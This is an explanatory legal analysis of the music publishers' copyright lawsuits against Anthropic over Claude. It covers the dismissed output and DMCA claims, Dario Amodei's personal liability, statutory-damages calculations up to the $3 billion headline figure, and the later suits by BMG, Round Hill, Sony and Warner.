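Judges sometimes allow a plaintiff to plead without details that only the defendant has. The Ninth Circuit said so in *Soo Park v. Thompson* (2017), a case about a detective accused of pressuring a witness. That rule helps the publishers with the training claim, because only Anthropic knows exactly what is in its datasets. It helps them much less with Claude's answers, because they can ask Claude for "Sweet Caroline" themselves, even though Anthropic has the records of other people's conversations.

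The publishers' first complaint in Concord I described how a request for a song about the death of Buddy Holly produced lines from Don McLean's "American Pie". None of the three versions of the Concord II complaint quotes an answer from a newer model. Perhaps the publishers thought their general allegations were enough. Their investigators may also have tried to get lyrics from the newer models and been stopped by the guardrails, which would be a more serious problem.

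Judge Lee is willing to draw inferences from specific allegations, such as the "non-human patterns" of downloading that the adult film companies described in their case against Meta. The music publishers had no equivalent record of Claude's answers.

#### How the publishers could fix it

The simplest way to fix the dismissed claims is to quote some infringing answers from Claude 4.5 or a later version. Courts often accept representative examples in cases about thousands of works, so the publishers probably won't need an example for each of the 20,517 songs to get past a motion to dismiss. They would still have to prove infringement of each song later.

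How the investigators obtained the examples would matter too. An ordinary request that produced a full lyric would be strong evidence. If they needed an elaborate trick, Anthropic would say that it had taken reasonable steps to prevent the copying and that the investigators had caused it.

Even if the publishers can't repair this claim, their training claim covers the same 20,517 compositions, and they could win it without proving that Claude ever output any of them. They could also still seek evidence about Claude's answers in discovery, because those answers are relevant to whether training harms the market for lyrics, and therefore to whether it is fair use.

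### The removal of names and copyright notices

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law, protects copyright management information separately from the song itself. Two of its prohibitions matter here:

1. **Removal.** Nobody may intentionally remove or alter the information without permission.
2. **Distribution.** Nobody may distribute a work, or copies of it, knowing that someone has removed the information without permission.

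Each prohibition has a second mental element. The defendant must also know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that the act will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" copyright infringement. Lawyers call this the double knowledge, or double scienter, requirement. A designer who crops a photographer's name out of a picture to fit a banner has removed the information on purpose, but may have had no reason to expect that this would help anyone infringe.

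The leading Ninth Circuit decision on the second element is *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018). Two photographers sued a company whose software stripped hidden data, including their names, from pictures of houses for sale. They lost because they could show only a general possibility that the missing data would help somebody infringe. The court wanted evidence that this was likely, such as an established pattern of infringement that the defendant knew or should have known about.

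Judge Lee applied both parts of the test in Concord I. In March 2025 she dismissed the first version of the publishers' claim because they had not specifically alleged that Anthropic intentionally removed information from their songs, Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported. That October she accepted a new version. According to Loeb & Loeb, she found it plausible that Anthropic had chosen algorithms that removed the information. The Concord II complaint contains much the same allegation, so on this point Anthropic needed an argument she had not already rejected.

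#### The choice of a text extractor

The publishers' main evidence is the 2021 discussion in which Mann and Kaplan rejected an extraction tool, identified by the publishers as jusText, for leaving too much "useless junk". In the example a colleague sent the two men, the tool had kept a page's footnotes, the copyright owner's name and a "© 2019" notice. Another tool, Newspaper, had removed all of them, which the staff considered "a significant improvement".

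If these allegations are true, they are good evidence that Anthropic knew what the software would do, but weaker evidence of why it wanted the notices removed. The publishers argue that Claude would otherwise have learned to print a copyright notice beside a lyric, which would have shown users where the words came from, and that Anthropic concealed its infringement by removing the notices.

The staff may have wanted cleaner text. Mann said he hoped the "model will learn to ignore the boilerplate", which sounds more like a concern about quality than a plan to hide anything. The page in the example had footnotes, and the publishers don't say it contained lyrics. A jury might still infer concealment, but it would need to reject the simpler explanation that the staff wanted to improve the text.

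Other people also did much of the removal. The publishers say that the creators of The Pile, one of the datasets Anthropic used, had already run similar extractors on its web pages. Anthropic could not be liable for removing notices that were gone when the data arrived. For those copies, the publishers would have to rely on the prohibition on distribution and show that Anthropic distributed the lyrics to someone. The obvious evidence would be an answer in which Claude printed them, so the lack of examples weakens this claim as well.

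#### *Doe v. GitHub*

On 16 September 2026, between the publishers' oppositions and Judge Lee's ruling, the Ninth Circuit decided *Doe v. GitHub*. Anonymous programmers had sued OpenAI, Microsoft and Microsoft's code-sharing site, GitHub. The companies had used public code to build Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Many of the programmers' licences let anyone reuse the code if they kept the author's name and copyright notice with it. The programmers complained that Copilot reproduced their code without the names and notices.

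In *Doe v. GitHub*, Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the claims about copyright management information in 2024 because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their work. Trial judges disagreed about whether the DMCA requires an identical copy, so he allowed an early appeal on that question. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

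Anthropic brought the decision to Judge Lee's attention the next day in Concord I, where it is seeking summary judgment on the same kind of claim, and offered to file a short extra brief. Unlike the rulings on Claude's answers, the decision comes from the court whose decisions bind her. It may well explain why a claim that was good enough in October 2025 failed in November 2026.

The publishers have a reasonable way to distinguish the Copilot case. Copilot typically suggests code that differs at least slightly from the original, which makes it hard to say that anyone removed a notice from the programmer's work. An extractor discards the footer of a lyrics page but leaves the words of the song unchanged, so the result is an identical copy of the lyric even if the DMCA requires one.

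#### Whether lyrics are a complete work

In its August motion, Anthropic argued that the DMCA's ban on removing copyright management information applies only to complete copyrighted works. It said the publishers had never alleged that it possessed their complete compositions, with both words and music.

This argument fits poorly with the rest of copyright law, under which copying the lyrics alone can infringe. If Anthropic is right, a lyrics page could be an infringing copy of "Rocket Man", yet no one could unlawfully remove Elton John's name from it. The publishers could point out that the statute protects information attached to "copies" of a work and that they license lyrics sites to display such copies. They could also look for songs whose lyrics are registered as a separate work.

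Anthropic's statement about complete compositions is harder to accept as fact, because the complaint says Anthropic downloaded and scanned songbooks containing the printed music. But the songbooks give the publishers' claim little support, since the publishers themselves say the torrented files kept their notices. Extracting text from a scanned book would normally have left out the musical notation, so the result would again be only part of the composition.

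The DMCA claim about extractors may be the hardest of the dismissed claims to repair. The publishers could fix the claim about Claude's output by quoting a few of its answers, but adding facts about extractors won't help if Judge Lee has decided that the DMCA doesn't apply to lyrics without music.

### Whether Amodei infringed directly

The publishers sued Amodei for direct infringement by torrenting, but they don't allege that he downloaded anything from LibGen or PiLiMi himself. In his motion, his lawyers said the complaint devotes nearly 200 paragraphs to copying by others and "asserts zero facts of any unlawful copying by Dr. Amodei himself".

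The publishers replied on 31 August that a chief executive infringes directly if he authorises or directs the copying, PayAuthors reported. They say Amodei did so for both pirate libraries.

The Ninth Circuit's law gives each side something to work with:

| Decision | What it says | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| *Committee for Idaho's High Desert v. Yost* (1996) | A company officer is personally liable for wrongs that he "authorizes or directs" | The publishers |
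| *VHT v. Zillow* (2019) | Someone may be a direct infringer if they controlled or "instigated" the copying | The publishers, to a degree |
| *Subafilms v. MGM-Pathe* (1994) | Authorising someone else's copying is a form of contributory infringement | Amodei |

*Yost* involved people who had taken over an environmental group's name. Under that decision, an officer can't escape liability by saying he was only acting for the company, but it doesn't decide whether an officer who orders copying commits direct or contributory infringement. *Zillow* concerned photographs on a property website and whether the site had done enough to be responsible for copies its system made. It didn't address an executive's instructions to staff.

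*Subafilms*, a case about videocassettes of the Beatles film *Yellow Submarine*, is closer on the wording. The Copyright Act gives an owner the exclusive right "to do and to authorize" copying. The Ninth Circuit held that Congress added "to authorize" to confirm that contributory infringement exists, though the phrase could be read to mean that anyone who authorises a copy infringes directly.

*Yost* and *Subafilms* can be consistent with each other. Amodei could be personally liable for ordering a download, as *Yost* suggests, and the proper claim against him could be contributory infringement, as *Subafilms* suggests. The publishers already have that claim, so Judge Lee could grant Amodei's motion without deciding that chief executives aren't liable for ordering piracy.

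The distinction between direct and contributory infringement still matters to Amodei, because only the contributory claim requires proof of intent. If the direct claim stays dismissed, his liability, not just the size of any award, will depend on evidence about his state of mind.

#### Mann's different position

Mann did not file a motion of his own, probably because he can't plausibly say that he left the copying to others. According to the April complaint, he wrote to colleagues on 7 June 2021 that he was "[c]urrently pulling libgen". The publishers also say that Anthropic confirmed in written answers in Bartz, the authors' case, that Mann had torrented the LibGen files. He can still argue that the download was fair use or that the publishers sued too late.

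Two other employees allegedly downloaded the PiLiMi files, so Mann could make the same argument as Amodei about any song that was only in those files. That argument would not have removed the whole count, which may be why he didn't raise it in August.

#### What a new claim against Amodei would need

Stronger language about Amodei's role probably won't be enough. The publishers already alleged in their April complaint that he and Mann "personally directed, approved, and controlled" the torrenting, and called them its "moving forces". They also alleged that Mann had torrented with Amodei's "participation" when both worked at OpenAI, but they didn't describe anything Amodei did, and that download took place before Anthropic existed.

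The publishers would be better placed if they could show that Amodei helped to carry out a download, such as by choosing the files or setting up the computer. Discovery or another session of questioning with Mann might produce such evidence. Otherwise, they may decide that the contributory claim is enough, since it covers the same 714 songs and the same conduct.

### What continues and what happens next

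The torrenting claim against Anthropic continues, and so does the training claim for all 20,517 songs. The publishers have more evidence for the downloads than for anything else in the case. Anthropic's main defences to both claims depend on evidence that a judge can't weigh on a motion to dismiss, so its silence about them in August is weak evidence about their merits.

As of early December, the publishers don't appear to have filed a third amended complaint. If they do, Anthropic and Amodei can ask Judge Lee to dismiss the revised claims again. If the publishers let the deadline pass, the dismissed claims will stay out and the rest of the case will continue. Either way, Anthropic will eventually have to file an answer, which admits or denies each allegation and lists its defences. The answer should show whether Anthropic relies on fair use to defend the torrenting, and whether it pleads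 the three-year limit or claim splitting.

No trial date is known. The judge could rule on summary judgment in Concord I before any trial here, and her ruling may change what both sides think is worth arguing, particularly about copyright management information, because Anthropic has cited *Doe v. GitHub* in that case too.

The judge is also hearing a very similar lawsuit, which BMG brought in March 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked her to dismiss with prejudice BMG's claims about newer Claude models' answers and about copyright management information, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026). That motion also relies on *Doe v. GitHub*, and the hearing is set for 24 February 2027.

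## How the $3 billion is calculated and what an award could be

The $3 billion is roughly the most a jury could award if the publishers proved infringement of every song in Exhibit B, the list for the claims about Claude. In the complaint, Concord Music Group and the other publishers ask for up to $150,000 per song but don't give a total. They supplied one in a press statement, which put the "potential statutory damages" at more than $3 billion, as Music Business Worldwide reported. The calculation is:

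20,517 songs × $150,000 = $3,077,550,000

Complete Music Update published the same sum but mistakenly described all 20,517 songs as downloads from pirate websites. At the same rate, the 499 songs in Concord I come to about $75 million.

### The range for each song

Awards ordinarily range from $750 to $30,000 per song, but can reach $150,000 if the publishers prove wilfulness. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 504* (2024), the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer proves that it didn't know and had no reason to think it was infringing.

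| Award per song | 714 songs (torrenting) | 20,517 songs (training and output) |
|---|---|---|
| $200, innocent infringement | $142,800 | $4,103,400 |
| $750, ordinary minimum | $535,500 | $15,387,750 |
| $3,000, approximate Bartz settlement rate | $2,142,000 | $61,551,000 |
| $30,000, ordinary maximum | $21,420,000 | $615,510,000 |
| $150,000, maximum if wilful | $107,100,000 | $3,077,550,000 |

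Without proof of wilfulness, the training claim can be worth at most about $616 million, a fifth of the $3 billion. The torrenting claim could bring from $535,500 to $107.1 million for the same 714 songs.

At the authors' settlement rate of $3,000 per book, the two lists together come to about $63.7 million, or 2% of $3 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay another $3,000 for each work above 500,000, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), an announcement by one of the authors' law firms. But a settlement price is discounted for the plaintiffs' risk of losing, so it is a poor guide to what a jury would award if the publishers won.

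If Anthropic infringed all 20,517 songs, the minimum award would be about $15.4 million, even if Anthropic showed that the publishers had lost almost nothing. It probably can't get the $200 rate. The publishers sued over the training in 2023, so Anthropic had reason to think it might be infringing when it trained the newer models. The publishers also say the torrented songbooks typically carry a printed warning against copying. Under the Copyright Act, a defendant generally can't plead innocence to reduce damages if the published copy it had access to carried a proper copyright notice.

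### One award per song

A court counts infringed works, not acts of infringement. The House of Representatives' notes on the 1976 Copyright Act explain that an infringer owes a single sum for a work "no matter how many acts of infringement are involved". If Anthropic downloaded "Rocket Man" in six songbooks, uploaded pieces of each one and later trained three versions of Claude on the lyrics, it would still owe only one award for "Rocket Man".

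Defendants who are jointly liable for infringing a song share one award, so suing the two founders doesn't increase the number of awards. The publishers could collect each award from any of the defendants liable for it, but only once.

For the same reason, a song on both lists counts once. If no song is on both, there are 21,231 works and the maximum is about $3.18 billion. If Exhibit B includes all the torrented songs, the maximum stays at $3.08 billion. The torrenting claim adds at most 3.5% to the headline figure, but the whole award would come from it if the training and output claims failed.

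The calculation is less certain for songs that appear in both lawsuits. The single award covers all infringements "involved in the action", which suggests that the publishers could receive one award for a song in Concord I, for the older models, and another in Concord II, for the newer ones. Anthropic would call that double recovery, and its argument would be much stronger if Judge Lee combined the cases. No more than 499 songs could be in both, so the dispute involves at most $75 million.

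### Whether the publishers registered in time

Late registration could remove more songs from the count. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 412*, an owner can't get statutory damages or lawyers' fees if the infringement began before the owner registered the work, unless the owner registered it within three months of first publishing it. In *Statutory Damages Under the Copyright Act*, the copyright lawyer Astrachan (2023) quotes a ruling that this rule "leaves no room for discretion", so a judge can't waive it even if the infringement was especially bad.

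The publishers allege that they have registered every song on both lists, but they don't say when in the body of the complaint. Registration is enough to bring the lawsuit, but whether the publishers qualify for statutory damages also depends on when they registered each song. For example, if a publisher released a song in 2016 but didn't register it until March 2023, it couldn't get statutory damages for the torrenting, because Anthropic had already finished both of its pirate downloads.

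The training claim is less clear, because Anthropic trained the models in this case after 2023 but may have copied the same lyrics earlier. In *Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel* (2008), a clothing company began copying a rival's label before the rival registered it and continued afterwards. The Ninth Circuit treated the later copying as a continuation of the earlier copying and refused statutory damages for all of it. Anthropic could argue that it has trained on lyrics continuously since 2021 and that any later registration therefore came too late.

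The publishers' best answer is their argument that training each new model is a fresh infringement. Anthropic could argue that its training was one continuous infringement only as a fallback, because that would be in tension with its position that training is lawful.

The rule applies to foreign works too. Nine of the nineteen plaintiffs are British or Swedish companies. Owners of foreign songs can sue in the United States without registering them, so some may have registered late, or only when a lawsuit seemed likely. But large publishers usually register their famous songs promptly, and many of the songs in this case are decades old, so late registration will probably reduce the total without eliminating it.

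A song that fails this test stays in the case. Its owner can still ask for an injunction and for its own actual losses and Anthropic's profits from the infringement, but has to prove the amounts.

### Whether a songbook is one work

The Copyright Act also treats "all the parts of a compilation" as one work when a court calculates statutory damages. A compilation is a work made by selecting and arranging existing material, which describes most songbooks. Anthropic could therefore argue that it owes one award per songbook, however many songs it contains.

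#### The Ninth Circuit's approach

The Ninth Circuit's main decision on this question is its second ruling in the Zillow case, about photographs of houses. VHT, a photography company, had registered its database of pictures as a compilation. Zillow argued that it owed only one award for all 2,700 pictures at issue. Judge McKeown (2023), writing for a three-judge panel in *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc.*, rejected that argument and allowed an award for each picture.

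The panel started from the legal definition of a compilation and also considered whether the pictures had "independent economic value", meaning value apart from the collection. VHT licensed them singly or by property, which suggested they had such value. McKeown borrowed a comparison from another appeals court, which had compared a collection to a quilt and asked whether a patch "lives its own copyright life" once removed. Neither economic value nor how an owner registered the works decides the question alone.

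This favours the music publishers, because a song such as "Every Breath You Take" earns most of its money outside songbooks. They also aren't suing over the selection or order of the songs in the books.

Anthropic could point out that Zillow copied differently. Zillow chose individual pictures for their content and never copied VHT's arrangement of them. Anthropic allegedly copied whole songbooks, including the arrangement, and there is no sign that it cared which songs they contained. The panel based its reasoning partly on how Zillow copied the pictures, though a judge could still decide that each song is a separate work.

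#### The opposite answer

The Fifth Circuit (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in record companies' case against Grande, an internet provider. It held that recordings from the same album count as one work, even if customers can buy each song separately. Complete Music Update (2024) reported that a jury had awarded $33,333 for each of 1,403 recordings, or about $46.8 million in total. The appeals court ordered a new trial on damages. Grande said only 662 works qualified, which would have cut the award to about $22 million.

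The Fifth Circuit acknowledged that five other appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, consider independent economic value, but it thought they had departed from the words of the statute. It also upheld Grande's liability on a theory the Supreme Court has since rejected in *Cox*, but its reasoning about albums doesn't depend on that theory. Judge Lee has to follow the Ninth Circuit, so this disagreement would help Anthropic mainly if the Supreme Court took up the question.

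The U.S. Copyright Office's registration guide *Collective Works* also warns that a collective work, such as an anthology or other compilation of separate works, counts as a single work for statutory damages. McKeown's panel considered similar guidance about photograph databases and declined to treat it as decisive.

#### One songbook counted both ways

*The Best Songs Ever*, one of the torrented books the publishers name, includes "Candle in the Wind" and "Every Breath You Take". Suppose that ten songs in the book are on the publishers' list and that Anthropic has no defence:

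| | Ten separate works | One compilation |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $7,500 | $750 |
| Ordinary maximum | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| Maximum if wilful | $1,500,000 | $150,000 |

The torrenting claim wouldn't necessarily shrink by nine-tenths. The publishers say they found many hundreds of books, and a song that also appears in a second book could support a separate award there. They also say Anthropic took individual pieces of sheet music, which aren't compilations. The more of the 714 songs they can find in such files, the less this argument matters.

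It should matter even less to the training claim, because Anthropic can't turn 20,517 lyrics into one work by putting them in one dataset. In *WB Music v. RTV* (2006), a case brought by music publishers, the Second Circuit held that a compilation made without the owners' permission doesn't merge their songs for this purpose. That ruling doesn't bind Judge Lee, but the opposite rule would reward an infringer for copying more songs at once. The ruling helps the publishers less with the songbooks, since companies such as Hal Leonard had permission to make those.

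### Who sets the amount

The Copyright Act sets statutory damages at the amount "the court considers just", but the Supreme Court held in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998) that the Constitution entitles either side to have a jury choose the amount. A judge had ordered C. Elvin Feltner, who owned television stations, to pay Columbia $8.8 million for infringing copyright in 440 television episodes. After Feltner won the right to a jury, the jury awarded Columbia $31.7 million.

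The publishers have demanded a jury. Jurors couldn't realistically examine 20,517 songs one by one, so they would probably set one figure for all the songs, or a few figures for different groups. Judge Lee has suggested trying a representative sample first, which could make the choice of songs important. A sample full of hits like "Sweet Caroline" might lead to a higher figure than one that included obscure album tracks.

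Jurors may consider the publishers' losses and Anthropic's gains, even though the publishers don't have to prove either. They may also consider how large an award would deter others. The publishers will say that a few million dollars would be insignificant to Anthropic, which they valued at $350 billion or more in January. Even the full $3.08 billion would be less than 1% of that. Anthropic will want the jury to consider what a licence for the lyrics would have cost.

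### What counts as wilful infringement

In the Ninth Circuit, a copyright owner proves wilfulness by showing that the infringer knew it was infringing, recklessly disregarded the owner's rights, or deliberately avoided learning of them. Proof of deliberate copying isn't enough, because a person can copy a song on purpose while honestly believing that the law allows it.

In the Zillow case, a jury found wilful infringement, but the Ninth Circuit overturned that finding for 2,700 pictures because Zillow had reasonably believed that the companies supplying them had the necessary licences. After another trial, the judge awarded $800 each for most of the pictures and $200 each for 388 others, which he found that Zillow had infringed innocently.

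#### Good faith and fair use

An honest and reasonable belief in fair use can protect a company from a finding of wilfulness, even if a court later decides that the use wasn't fair. The Ninth Circuit held in *Evergreen Safety Council v. RSA Network* (2012) that someone who keeps using a work after a complaint doesn't infringe wilfully if they reasonably and honestly believe they have the right to use it. Anthropic knew from the publishers' first lawsuit that they objected, but that doesn't prove it knew it was breaking the law.

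Good faith usually doesn't cancel the award. Courts can waive statutory damages when an infringer had reasonable grounds to believe its use was fair, but only for nonprofit educational institutions, libraries and archives, their staff, and public broadcasters. Anthropic is a commercial company, so this exception doesn't cover it. A reasonable belief in fair use would lower its maximum from $150,000 to $30,000 per song and leave the minimum at $750.

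#### Training

Anthropic has a strong argument that it didn't infringe wilfully by training Claude. Two federal judges, Alsup and Chhabria, excused training on books in June 2025, before the three models named in the January complaint came out, and it would be hard to call a company reckless for sharing their view.

The timing helps Anthropic only partly, though. Concord II also covers other models released after the publishers amended their Concord I complaint in April 2025. Two of these, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, came out that May, before either ruling. Even for the named models, Anthropic may have copied some of the lyrics before the rulings. It has said that the web data for Claude 4.5 Haiku ran to February 2025, and the data for Claude 4.5 Opus to May. The publishers can also argue that neither judge considered song lyrics, and that Alsup thought the case would have been different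 if Claude's answers had infringed copyright. If Judge Lee rejects fair use in Concord I, Anthropic will find it harder to claim good faith for any model it later trains on the same songs.

The good-faith argument is probably the biggest obstacle to an award near $3 billion. If it succeeds, the publishers could win the training claim for every song and still be limited to $616 million.

#### Torrenting

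The publishers have a better chance of proving wilfulness over the torrented songbooks. They can use Mann's testimony and the internal messages that called the pirate libraries illegal. They also allege that the defendants took "multiple steps to conceal" the torrenting. Proof of this would suggest that the defendants knew they were doing something wrong, but the complaint has little detail about those steps apart from Anthropic's alleged silence in Concord I.

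Anthropic could reply that its founders knew the libraries were illegal but believed that copying books for training was lawful, whatever the source. Chhabria later accepted a version of that argument for Meta, which makes the belief look more reasonable. But the jury would have to decide what the founders believed in 2021 and 2022, which a 2025 ruling can't prove. Anthropic's later reluctance to train on pirated books "for legal reasons" suggests that at least some people there had doubts.

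Wilfulness raises the maximum without requiring a large award. The first Zillow jury found wilful infringement and still chose only $1,500 per picture.

### What other courts have awarded

In 2019, a jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion for 10,017 works, or about $99,830 per work. The Fourth Circuit ordered a new trial on damages before the Supreme Court reversed on liability, according to Orrick's *Cox Communications Secures Historic Supreme Court Victory in Internet Copyright Case* (2026).

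Two older cases are better guides to what can survive an appeal. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman, shared songs on the Kazaa network, and record companies sued her over 24 of them. Three juries heard her case and reached very different figures:

- $222,000 in 2007, or $9,250 per song
- $1.92 million in 2009, or $80,000 per song
- $1.5 million in 2010, or $62,500 per song

The trial judge cut the last award to $54,000. In 2012 the Eighth Circuit restored the original $222,000, which was all the record companies still sought. Joel Tenenbaum, a student in Boston, owed $675,000 for 30 songs. His trial judge cut that to $67,500, but the First Circuit threw out the reduction and later upheld the full award.

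| Case | Works | Award per work | Same rate for 20,517 songs | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | 10,017 | About $99,830 | $2.05 billion | Undone |
| Grande | 1,403 | $33,333 | $684 million | New damages trial ordered |
| Tenenbaum | 30 | $22,500 | $462 million | Upheld |
| Thomas-Rasset | 24 | $9,250 | $190 million | Upheld |
| Zillow, second trial | 2,312 of 2,700 | $800 | $16 million | Upheld |

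The juries in all these music cases found wilful infringement, but none awarded the $150,000 maximum. Even the Cox jury awarded only two-thirds of it. The awards otherwise varied widely, and the three Thomas-Rasset verdicts show how much juries can differ over the same conduct. The high awards that survived on appeal covered only a few dozen songs, so they don't show that a court would accept the same rate for 20,000 songs.

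### The constitutional limit

A judge can reduce an award that has no reasonable support in the evidence, usually by offering the winner a choice between a smaller sum and a new trial. The constitutional guarantee of due process also protects defendants from extreme penalties. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), a railway had overcharged two sisters 66 cents each for train tickets, and each sister won a $75 penalty under state law. The Supreme Court upheld the penalties, although each was more than 100 times the loss. It said a penalty violates due process only if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable".

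Anthropic would prefer the stricter test for punitive damages, which juries add to punish especially bad conduct. The Supreme Court has said that, under that test, awards of more than nine times the actual harm will rarely be acceptable. The Eighth Circuit refused to apply the test in Thomas-Rasset's case, as did the First Circuit in Tenenbaum's. One reason is that Congress sets the range for statutory damages in advance, so a defendant has warning of what it might owe.

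A more recent Ninth Circuit ruling, *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), is more useful to Anthropic. A jury found that a marketing company had made about 1.85 million illegal automated calls, and the legal minimum of $500 per call brought the total to $925 million. The Ninth Circuit held that a total can be unconstitutional even if the amount for each violation is acceptable, though only in extreme cases. It sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether this total was unconstitutional, based on factors such as its size, the defendant's fault and awards in similar cases.

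That decision binds Judge Lee, and a $3 billion award would be an obvious candidate for the same review. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic could have licensed each lyric for training for $500. The licences would have cost about $10 million, and the maximum award would be 300 times that. Anthropic would argue that the publishers had used a law meant for individual songs to claim a sum far out of proportion to their loss.

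The publishers would answer that the total is large because Anthropic copied so many songs, and that a company shouldn't get a discount for infringing in bulk. They could also argue that damages proportional to a licence fee would let companies copy first and pay only if they lost in court. Neither side can be confident about the result. An award near the maximum would probably be at risk under the limit, but one of a few thousand dollars per song would be fairly safe.

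### Money outside the $3 billion

#### Removed copyright notices

The U.S. Code sets a separate award for the claim about copyright management information, between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of the 20,517 songs, the claim would add between $51.3 million and $512.9 million to the $3 billion.

The minimum is more than three times the ordinary minimum for infringement, and the rule about late registration doesn't apply. The count could also differ, because the law refers to violations, not works. The publishers might argue that every removal from every web page was a violation, while Anthropic might argue that running one extraction program was a single act. This probably doesn't matter for now, because Judge Lee appears to have dismissed the claim in November, with permission to amend it.

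#### Actual losses and profits

Instead of statutory damages, the publishers can choose to recover their own losses and any of Anthropic's profits that come from the infringement. They can choose at any time before final judgment, so they can see the evidence before deciding.

To recover Anthropic's profits, the publishers would have to prove revenue causally linked to the infringement, not just the company's total income. The Ninth Circuit required this link in *Polar Bear Productions v. Timex* (2004), a dispute over kayaking footage in a watch promotion. Here the publishers would need evidence that customers paid for Claude because of these lyrics. Most people who use it for programming or office work would presumably pay the same without them. If the publishers proved the revenue, Anthropic would have to prove its costs and how much of its profit came from things other than the infringement.

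The publishers' losses would mostly be unpaid licence fees. They could use their deals with music AI companies to estimate what Anthropic should have paid, but those deals cover different products. Their statement that the harm is "effectively impossible to measure" wouldn't help them prove a figure. They will almost certainly choose statutory damages for any song that qualifies, but may have to prove their losses for songs they registered too late.

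If the publishers win, they can also ask for interest and their lawyers' fees. The judge decides whether to award fees, and could order the publishers to pay Anthropic's if Anthropic wins.

### Three possible awards

The publishers could also lose every claim and get nothing. The following scenarios assume they win at least one. The numbers of songs and the awards per song are illustrations, not forecasts, and the scenarios leave out fees, interest and the claim about copyright notices.

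| | Torrenting only | Training, in good faith | Nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torrenting | Infringement, and in time | Too late | Infringement, and in time |
| Training | Fair use | Infringement | Infringement |
| Songs that qualify | 600 of 714 | 18,000 of 20,517 | All, with 500 songs on both lists, so 20,731 |
| Wilful | Yes | No | Yes |
| Jury's figure per song | $30,000 | $5,000 | $100,000 |
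| **Award** | **$18 million** | **$90 million** | **$2.07 billion** |
| Legal range for these songs | $450,000 to $90 million | $13.5 million to $540 million | $15.5 million to $3.11 billion |

In the torrenting scenario, Judge Lee follows the two judges who excused training in 2025 but doesn't adopt Chhabria's view of downloads. The publishers lose 114 songs because they can't find the file, prove ownership or show that the song was registered early enough. Each of the remaining 600 songs counts as a separate work, and the jury chooses an amount per work close to the one in Grande. If the judge instead treated each songbook as one work and the 600 songs came from 200 books, the award would fall to $6 million.

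In the good-faith scenario, the publishers prove that Anthropic copied each of the 18,000 lyrics for the newer models, and fair use fails for a reason that applies to every lyric, such as lost licence fees. The jury accepts that Anthropic honestly and reasonably relied on fair use, so it can't award more than $30,000 per song. It awards slightly more than the Bartz rate. Each additional $1,000 per song would add $18 million to the total.

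The publishers would get the largest award only if every song survived the challenges to ownership and registration, and the jury found that Anthropic was at least reckless in believing that training was lawful, even though two federal judges had agreed with it. The jury would also have to choose an amount per song as high as the one in Cox. Anthropic would appeal and ask the courts to reduce the award as unconstitutional. A cut to $3,000 per song would bring the $2.07 billion down to about $62 million.

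## Settlement, licences and the later music lawsuits

A settlement of Concord II would still leave Anthropic with several other music lawsuits. BMG, Round Hill Music, and the publishing arms of Sony and Warner all sued it in the same federal district between March and August 2026. Universal was already a plaintiff, so the publishing arms of all three major music companies are now suing Anthropic, as Music Business Worldwide noted in *Now Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic*. By late October, a music holdings company had also accused Anthropic of pirating songs to train Claude and removing their copyright information, according to Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog*.

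| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Songs listed | Claims | Judge and stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMG | 17 March | 493 | Training and output; torrenting; removal of copyright management information | Judge Lee; hearing on a partial motion to dismiss on 24 February 2027 |
| Round Hill | 17 August | 500, with plans to add thousands | Direct infringement; circumvention of access controls; removal of copyright management information | Early stage; jury trial demanded |
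| Sony and Warner | 28 August | Hundreds or more for torrenting, tens of thousands for training and output | Torrenting; contributory infringement by Amodei and Mann; training and output; removal of copyright management information | Early stage; possibly assigned at first to Judge Edward Chen |

At $150,000 per song, BMG's list comes to about $74 million and Round Hill's to $75 million. Round Hill says its case could be worth more than $1 billion, but only if it adds thousands of songs. Sony and Warner's case could be as large as Concord II, since every 10,000 songs on their list would add $1.5 billion to the theoretical maximum.

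### How the later suits differ from Concord II

Sony and Warner's suit is the closest to Concord II and includes the torrenting claims against Anthropic and both founders. The main difference is that Sony and Warner had never sued Anthropic before, so they can cover every version of Claude since the first, from March 2023, without any argument about claim splitting.

Sony, Warner and Round Hill sued more than three years after Claude 1 and Claude 2 came out, so their claims over those models depend on the discovery rule. The whole industry learned that Anthropic was training on lyrics when Concord I was filed in October 2023. The approaching third anniversary of that filing may explain why both of their suits came in August, about two months before it.

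BMG also repeats the torrenting claim, but only against the company. Its original complaint, filed in March, eight days before the Supreme Court decided *Cox*, also accused Anthropic of contributing to its users' copying and profiting from it. BMG has apparently dropped both of those claims, because the claim about copyright management information was fifth in the March complaint and PayAuthors describes it as third in the amended version.

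Round Hill also relies on the torrenting evidence from Bartz. It adds a claim that Anthropic bypassed technical barriers that control access to copyrighted works, for which the law allows up to $2,500 per act. It also asks the court to impound or destroy unauthorised copies held in "model weights", according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Round Hill’s Suno and Anthropic lawsuits*. The Concord II publishers' request for destruction doesn't mention the models. Losing a commercial model could cost Anthropic more than any likely award to Round Hill, but a judge would have to be willing to order that remedy.

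### Anthropic's reply and the question of one judge

Anthropic called Sony and Warner's case "the third lawsuit from the same lawyers" and said it recycled allegations already before the courts (Hong, 2026, *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft*). Anthropic also said Bartz had established that training is fair use.

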